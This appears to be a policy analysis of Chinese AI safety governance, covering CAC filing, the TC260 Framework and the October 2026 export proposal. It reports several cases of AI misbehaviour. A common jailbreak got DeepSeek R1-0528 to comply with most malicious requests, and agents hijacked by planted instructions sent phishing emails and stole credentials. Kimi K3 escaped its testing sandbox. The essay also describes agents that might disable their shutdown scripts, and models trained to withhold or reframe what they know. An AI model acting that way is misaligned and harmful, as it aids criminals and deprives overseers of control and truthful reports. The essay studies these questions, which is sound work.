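One of China's seven most senior officials warned of unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In his first keynote at the Shanghai conference, in July 2026, Xi Jinping told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's risks and said that AI should "always remain under human control". Graylin and colleagues report that a leading AI safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me".

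Xi repeated the point about human control in Washington that September. The two governments agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) points out that neither agreed to slow down. Shortly before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a coordinated slowdown, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". So Beijing wants humans to stay in control of AI but doesn't accept that this requires building it more slowly.

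State Security Minister Chen Yixin described a different danger in an article on 13 September 2026, writing that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. A cyberattack on that scale would be a catastrophe by any definition, but it would come from a foreign model in hostile hands. One way to respond is to build stronger Chinese models for defence, so Chen's warning could speed up Chinese AI as easily as restrain it.

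### Which of these bind anyone

The Interim Measures, which contain the political rules, are binding, but the Framework isn't. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 of the Framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. A cautious company might treat that as a reason to comply, but it breaks no law by ignoring the Framework's advice on weapons data.

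Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards within four months of the first Framework. But China's first national standards on AI security, finalised in 2025, addressed current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. The chatbot standard omitted the passage on self-replicating AI in its 2024 predecessor. China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new legal duties.

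The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closer to a rule. The CAC and other agencies told developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" among the risks, a term that covers ordinary malfunctions as well as an AI that resists its operators. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?*, translates the document's title as "Opinions", a type of Chinese policy paper that sets a direction for agencies and companies but usually carries no penalties of its own.

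Xi's statements aren't law either, though officials who want promotion have strong reason to act on them. The emergency plan assigns tasks to government bodies, not developers. Leaving aside the AI export controls of autumn 2026, none of these texts legally requires a Chinese company to test a model for dangerous abilities before training a stronger one or using it in-house.

### Strict on politics, lax on misuse

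A model can be heavily censored and still comply with malicious requests. CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was heavily censored in Chinese. Testers also gave it openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safety training. CAISI reported that R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of these requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. R1-0528 was still the most secure of the three DeepSeek models in the evaluation.

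CAISI also tested agents built on R1-0528 by planting malicious instructions for them to encounter. These agents were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to abandon the user's task and follow the malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

CAISI is part of a rival government, and there are two more reasons to treat its results with caution. American developers may have trained their models against this particular jailbreak because it was common, in which case a newer one might produce a smaller gap. The political and malicious-request results also aren't directly comparable, because CAISI did not report whether the same jailbreak would get past DeepSeek's political training. It might well have, since Huawei's extra-censored version of R1 blocked forbidden content far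 less reliably when testers disguised their requests.

The results show that a model can keep to the Party's line in ordinary use, which is what Chinese officials mainly check, even when a well-known trick is enough to make it help with almost any criminal request. They don't show that DeepSeek made its political controls more robust than its safeguards against misuse.

Newer Chinese models may be better protected. CAISI's 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 found that it may be more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated, but it still blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. TC260 also says in version 3.0 of its Framework that users can remove an open model's protections and that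 its developer can't repair every copy.

### What Chinese laboratories publish about dangerous abilities

In August 2026 Z.ai said its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and had vetted security partners evaluate it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks. Z.ai's restriction was temporary, and the company can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

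The delay fits the definition of a brake, although a short one. Z.ai presented it as the company's own decision, and it had nothing to do with core socialist values. It was also a change from the company's previous release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* noted that Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

Other companies have taken safety measures that are harder to assess from outside. In the autumn of 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's methods for stopping agents from gaming their rewards, and Moonshot's steps to curb offensive hacking with Kimi. Moonshot had reason to act, because in August Kimi K3 had got around the sandbox, or isolated environment, in which the British government's AI Security Institute was testing it.

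State-backed institutions publish more about catastrophic risk than most of the companies. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, released a plan for managing frontier risks along with results from its own tests. CAICT invited companies to submit models for evaluation in June and July 2026, with certificates for those that passed. The exercise is voluntary, so a company with a worrying model can choose not to submit it.

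Z.ai signed commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to manage severe risks from its models, and other Chinese companies joined later. None of them had fulfilled the commitments by the summer of 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Chinese companies also made a second round of pledges among themselves, which DeepSeek did not join.

Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged in a September 2026 interview that China still lacked regular professional testing of models' guardrails, and testing for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. In the same article, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another official expert describes a planned system of company self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators, most of which already exists for political content.

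Concordia AI, which runs its own tests of leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. One would expect these results if developers work hardest on the harms that users and journalists can see.

### How seriously do officials take catastrophe?

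Sheehan and Singer think the concern is at least partly real. TC260 released the 2025 version of its Framework at the CAC's domestic Cybersecurity Week, a week before the United Nations General Assembly, which would have been the obvious venue if the committee had written it mainly to impress foreigners. They also point out that the Party has a motive even without concern for humanity at large, because an AI outside human control would also be outside the Party's control. In May 2026, Sheehan judged in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the leadership had not made up its mind about it.

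Graylin was more sceptical after visiting Shanghai. He said regulators were still mainly concerned with political content, and leading laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. The laboratories gave little priority to loss of control, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* similarly described people in the industry that spring as preoccupied with chip restrictions, filing and content compliance. A critic quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used earlier safety talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information, often sending diplomats without technical expertise.

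Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different people. Xi, the experts around TC260 and some state laboratories talk about losing control of AI, while the officials who review chatbots and the companies that build them spend their time on content. The sceptics have better evidence about what has happened so far. Officials have repeatedly sent models back because of their political answers, but there is no well-known case of them stopping a Chinese laboratory from training or using a model in China because it was too dangerous.

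But the sceptics' evidence is quickly becoming outdated. Graylin's conversations took place before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and TC260 published version 3.0. On 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it was becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

Several people at Chinese laboratories also blamed their thin testing on American chip restrictions. They told Graylin that the restrictions leave them with less computing power for evaluations, and that a laboratory short of resources will skimp on testing. This explanation is plausible, although it suits companies that want more chips, because searching a model for dangerous abilities takes many long runs on the same hardware that trains the next model. Political tests take far less computing power, and a laboratory can put 2,000 questions to a chatbot in an afternoon.

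## Could political control turn into control of catastrophic risk?

Officials who can keep a chatbot offline because of its answers about Xi Jinping could, in principle, keep one offline because it can help someone make a pathogen. So far they have used this power mainly to control content, but it could grow into a check on catastrophic risk. The case for expecting this rests on three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the CAC already has most of the necessary powers, that the Party has its own reasons to fear dangerous AI, and that Chinese engineers are learning the necessary skills.

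### Powers the CAC already has

The CAC can test public models before launch and block them, so Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that filing might one day become a strong tool for governing frontier risks.

The history of filing makes the idea more plausible, because the CAC added its pre-launch test to an existing registry without any new law. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Article 17 of the Measures also calls for a security assessment under "relevant state provisions", a phrase loose enough to cover questions about nerve agents. The CAC could probably add such questions to its tests without seeking approval, and companies that wanted to launch on time would have little choice but to cooperate.

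The examiners wouldn't all have to work for the CAC. In 2018, China introduced a security assessment for new internet technologies that also involved the public-security authorities. The April 2023 draft of the Measures relied on that assessment, before the CAC took over enforcement alone. Officials could bring other agencies back in and could also hire CAICT, the government think tank that already tests for dangerous abilities when companies volunteer.

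Some Chinese scholars want to go further. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a roundtable at the Supreme People's Court in May 2026. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would be subject to a security assessment and export controls, and developers would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a ban on publishing weights that could help someone synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems.

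Huang's test is based on what a model can do, so it would count as a restraint on catastrophic risk by any definition. Chen's top tier depends on what officials count as national security, a term Beijing uses very broadly. Neither proposal had made it into legislation when Cheung and Wang wrote in August.

### Why filing is a poor starting point

Filing does not cover dangerous models that a laboratory uses only in-house, and it may not cover new versions of chatbots already on the CAC's list. Adding questions about weapons to the tests would not fix either problem.

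Lack of expertise is another obstacle. A content examiner can recognise a forbidden answer about Tiananmen by reading it. Judging an answer about pathogens means telling a working laboratory method from a plausible one that would fail, which takes a biologist. To test a model's hacking ability, the examiner needs a simulated network and time to let the model attack it. The CAC's shortage of expertise is probably smallest in hacking, because it is also responsible for cybersecurity.

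Testing for dangerous abilities would be manageable only if officials chose models by ability, whereas the filing system selects them by audience. The CAC completed about 67 filings a month in September and October 2026. If a serious search for dangerous abilities kept a team of specialists busy for two weeks, testing every newly filed model would take more than 30 teams working at once. Two teams would be enough to test only the leading laboratories' new models, if those laboratories together finished three a month. In 2024 the CAC's director promised better standards for classifying and grading AI, which could lead to a separate track for the most capable models or for the chatbots with the most users.

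Political tests also affect what companies work on. If an answer about Xi could delay a laboratory's launch, but a jailbreak that yields help with anthrax is unlikely to, the laboratory will have its testers focus on political answers. More political testing can therefore leave less time for other safety testing, even if nobody intends that.

The record so far is mixed. TC260's 2024 standard included a passage on self-replicating AI, but the later national standard omits it. If the content system were expanding on its own to cover catastrophic risk, that passage should have been kept and extended.

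A planned standard for AI agents could reverse that. 国家标准委 (2026), the national standards authority, ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards, including one on basic *anquan* requirements for agents. Companies must follow a mandatory standard, while the chatbot standard is only recommended. It isn't yet known what the agent standard will test. It could require that operators can always stop an agent, or deal mostly with data leaks and forbidden content, since the word *anquan* in its title covers both.

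### The Party's own interest

An AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, so this argument doesn't depend on China's leaders having good intentions.

The commerce ministry used similar reasoning in October 2026 to explain why it wanted to control exports of some AI technologies. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), its spokesperson said that AI that can generate and alter malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. In the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities", it could endanger national security and humanity's common security. One stated aim was to keep AI under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China and the United States have also agreed that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

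Leaders who want to avoid a disaster may still reject the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Suppose China's leaders believe that holding back a risky model would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 2 percent to 1 percent, but would raise the chance of a decisive American lead by 5 percentage points. They should hold the model back only if they think losing control would be more than five times as bad as a decisive American lead. A leader who doubts that AI could escape control at all would see almost no benefit in holding models back and would never do it. These numbers are invented, but disagreement about such estimates can explain how a leader might sincerely want human control and still reject a slowdown, as Beijing did in September.

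The same fear also seems to be speeding up AI development already. AsiaOne reports that the hacking ability of models such as Anthropic's Mythos has prompted Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

The Party's interest also gives leaders much more reason to prevent some catastrophes than others. It gives them a strong reason to prevent an AI from escaping control and to stop criminals from attacking Chinese power grids, but a weaker reason to worry about a Chinese open-weight model that helps a criminal attack a hospital abroad. It gives them no reason to restrain the state's own use of AI, because a system that obeys the Party perfectly is under human control however much harm it does.

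### Do the engineers' skills carry over?

Chinese developers have spent more than three years teaching models to refuse some political questions and answer others that look similar. Biology poses much the same problem, because a model should explain to a nurse how an infection spreads but refuse to tell anyone how to make it spread faster. The technical standard's paired refusal thresholds would suit that task well if the question banks covered biology.

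Some of the methods for controlling political content and catastrophic risk are also the same. When Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained DeepSeek's R1, they addressed politics and other kinds of harm together. Sun and colleagues' method for protecting a model's reasoning doesn't depend on what the refused requests are about. A developer that has such tools for political reasons could adapt them to weapons-related requests in a few weeks.

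But experience with censoring models doesn't by itself make them safe. The heavily censored R1-0528 still complied with most of CAISI's malicious requests once testers added a common jailbreak. DeepSeek may have known how to prevent this but had no strong reason to, in which case a binding rule could quickly make its models safer. Or its refusal training may be too weak to stop a determined user on any subject. The second explanation better fits the Huawei model, whose safeguards often failed against disguised requests.

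Refusals offer the least protection in open-weight models, which include most of China's best-known models. Someone with the right examples could train the refusals out, as Perplexity did with R1's political censorship. Developers of these models therefore have to decide before release whether a model is too dangerous to publish, and they don't get practice in making that decision from political tuning.

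Political content control also gives developers little practice in preventing loss of control. Content tests check one answer at a time, but an agent may disable its own shutdown script halfway through a long task while everything it writes is politically acceptable. To catch this, testers have to watch what the agent does and check whether it behaves differently when it seems to recognise a test.

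### Training a model to say what it knows is false

Political training might even make models harder to keep safe. Qwen3 has learned to withhold information it evidently has. People trying to keep advanced AI under control rely on models to report truthfully on their own work, and many also read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Yet Qiu and colleagues found that R1's reasoning sometimes mentioned a sensitive topic that its final answer left out.

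A developer can censor a model without teaching it to lie, for example by training it to say that it can't discuss Tiananmen. But the technical standard makes that approach difficult for subjects close to politics, because it limits refusals there and still forbids certain answers, such as those that harm the country's image. The easiest way to meet both demands is to train the model to give the official account. Yang and colleagues measured a shift from refusal to reframing in Alibaba's models. Reframing is worse for honesty than refusal, even though users may find the new models more helpful.

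A model trained to give official answers on political subjects could stay honest about everything else, or it could learn more generally to tell the people grading it what they want to hear. The experiments on R1 and Qwen don't show which happens. Researchers could test this by giving an impossible programming task to two copies of a model, only one of which had political training. If that copy falsely reported success more often, its dishonesty would have spread beyond politics, and more political control would mean less safety.

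Censored models do have one use in safety research, which is testing ways to extract hidden information from a model. Casademunt and colleagues used them for this because researchers can check the facts that are hidden.

### The October 2026 export proposal

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, 23 of which concern AI (商务部, 2026). The proposal is a good test of the convergence idea because it would legally single out China's most capable models for reasons other than their political content.

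The line itself appeared in a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) summarises it. A large model would qualify if its training took more than $10^{26}$ calculations, if it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or if its ability put it in the world's top ten. The draft also covers models trained on sensitive data, certain agents, and chips:

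| What the draft lists | Proposed treatment | Aim it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| AI that generates and alters malicious code | Ban | Preventing mass harm |
| AI that helps find flaws in software | Restriction | Preventing mass harm, or keeping a useful weapon at home |
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Ban | Protecting state secrets |
| Models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restriction | Protecting sensitive data |
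| Agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Ban | Protecting state systems |
| Agents above a set level of performance | Restriction | Keeping a technological lead |
| Models above the thresholds for computing power, size or rank | Restriction | Keeping a technological lead |
| AI chip design and high-speed links for computing clusters | On the list | Keeping a technological lead |

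The aims in the last column are inferred from the wording, and some items could serve more than one aim. Only the two items about hacking clearly concern a dangerous ability. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run newspaper Global Times, cites analysts who said the controls were meant to protect national security and keep core technologies from leaving the country.

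The size threshold would cover more of China's leading models than the computing-power threshold. By Epoch AI's estimates, a Chinese model would need about 24 times as much computing power as Kimi K2 Thinking to cross the computing-power threshold, and even OpenAI's GPT-5 would fall short. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 would both exceed the size threshold, but the draft exempts technology that is already public, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July.

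The ranking threshold is the strongest evidence of the drafters' priorities. A model that can help someone make a virus is just as dangerous after ten better models have come out, but it would no longer be in the top ten. In the fuller text that iFeng carried, the ministry also said it would take technologies off the list once they were no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting a technological lead. It also makes some sense for hacking, since defenders with newer models can find and fix the flaws an older model would exploit, but much less for biological weapons.

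### Who could still get a dangerous model?

If a Chinese laboratory trained a model with 3 trillion parameters that turned out to be very good at breaking into computer networks, the proposal would place no limit on training it or using it in-house. Letting customers in Brazil use the model over the internet, through an app or an API, would not count as an export under the draft. The laboratory would need a licence to install the model on a Brazilian bank's own servers. If it published the weights for anyone to download, it would get an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as near-immediate once the laboratory has reported the release.

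So the bank, whose name and address officials would know, faces more scrutiny than an anonymous criminal who downloads the weights. This is nearly the opposite of what preventing catastrophe requires. Exempting online access is easier to defend, because the laboratory can watch for misuse and cut off an account, but it can't do either when the weights are on somebody else's machine.

The ban on malicious-code technology could change the outcome. If officials decided that the model's hacking skill brought it under the ban, the automatic licence presumably wouldn't apply and the laboratory couldn't publish the weights. The proposal would then work much as Huang wants. Nothing public so far shows how good at hacking a general-purpose model would have to be to fall under the ban.

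Beijing has reasons to regulate open release lightly. Cheung and Wang argue that it partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power, because developers around the world improve the models, and that it gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. An engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told them that publishing the weights changes little, since few people have the hardware to run such large models at a threatening scale. That is somewhat reassuring about mass misuse, but a single attacker with rented hardware doesn't need much scale. The lab leaders Graylin and colleagues met in July reported no government pressure to close their models.

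The draft also spares the foreign links Chinese developers depend on. Automatic licences would cover computing centres they own and run abroad, chips they have made abroad, and joint research. Companies seem to have shaped the draft, as they did the 2023 Measures. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that some of the AI items changed after the first draft and that the published version reflects many of the companies' concerns.

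Comments closed on 15 November, and no final version was publicly known by 5 December. Until one takes effect, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad. The Ministry of Commerce's list of the main details they must provide includes the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price, but no test results. Yuyuan Tantian said on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and could open-source and license their models abroad. Neither company had confirmed this. If it is true, officials can't have spent long looking for dangerous abilities, unless they relied on earlier tests.

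The proposal supports the claim about motives more than the claim about the CAC. Officials said human control was an aim and named a catastrophic use of AI. But the commerce and science ministries are in charge, and the content regulator's filing system has no visible role. If China develops real controls on catastrophic risk, they may come from trade and national security law instead.

The proposal would require a company to tell the government before it releases powerful weights, which the content rules do not. Officials could later make the automatic licence depend on a test. They could also apply the $10^{26}$ threshold to domestic training, so that a laboratory would have to report a large run before starting it. Either would be a small change to the rules and would reach models that the filing requirement doesn't cover.

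### When catastrophe becomes a reason for more control

Conversely, officials could use the danger of AI to justify more political control. They hardly need a new excuse to censor public chatbots, but it would help them more in areas that the content rules don't cover well, such as unpublished research, open weights and researchers' contacts abroad.

Political control may have begun to extend to catastrophic risk. In July 2026 the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models, Cheung and Wang write, citing Reuters. Officials at the meetings raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. This could stop a spy from selling the weights of a dangerous model, which would improve safety. But a broad secrecy law could also deter engineers from warning foreign colleagues, or the Chinese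 public, that a model has escaped its test environment, and controlling catastrophic risk depends on people reporting such problems.

A ban on open weights would involve a similar tradeoff. It would keep a model that can help make weapons away from criminals, but also from the outside researchers who measure its censorship and companies like Perplexity that remove it. People abroad would have only the filtered version on the developer's website. Similarly, a monitoring system that flags users who ask about nerve agents can flag users who ask about Falun Gong after someone adds a few terms to a list. Chinese providers already suspend users who keep entering forbidden material.

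Looking at which models a rule blocks helps distinguish a safety rule from a pretext. A rule against catastrophe would allow a model that discusses Tiananmen frankly but can't hack anything, and would block one that recites the Party's line on every subject but can break into a power grid. China's filing process, as it works today, would probably block the first and allow the second.

### Signs to watch for

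Speeches and voluntary frameworks will probably keep multiplying whatever happens, and a longer list of risks in an official document costs nobody anything. These events would be better evidence of convergence:

- A binding test for dangerous abilities, with a result that stops a launch. The planned mandatory standard on AI agents is one place where it could appear. A test of whether an agent accepts being shut down would count, and another bank of forbidden questions would not.
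- A duty that begins before the public is involved, such as having to report a training run above a set amount of computing power or test a model before staff use it.
- An exception to the automatic licence for open releases, covering models that can help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The final version of the export catalogue will show whether officials want one.
- Specialists in the right places. If the CAC's technical centres advertised for biologists and experienced hackers, or paid an outside institute to test every frontier model, that would show a change in priorities before any law did.
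- A launch that officials refuse or postpone because of what the model can do, when its political answers are in order.

The last of these would be the most convincing and the hardest to observe. The CAC doesn't announce refusals, so news of one would probably come from a company that had to explain a missed launch date.
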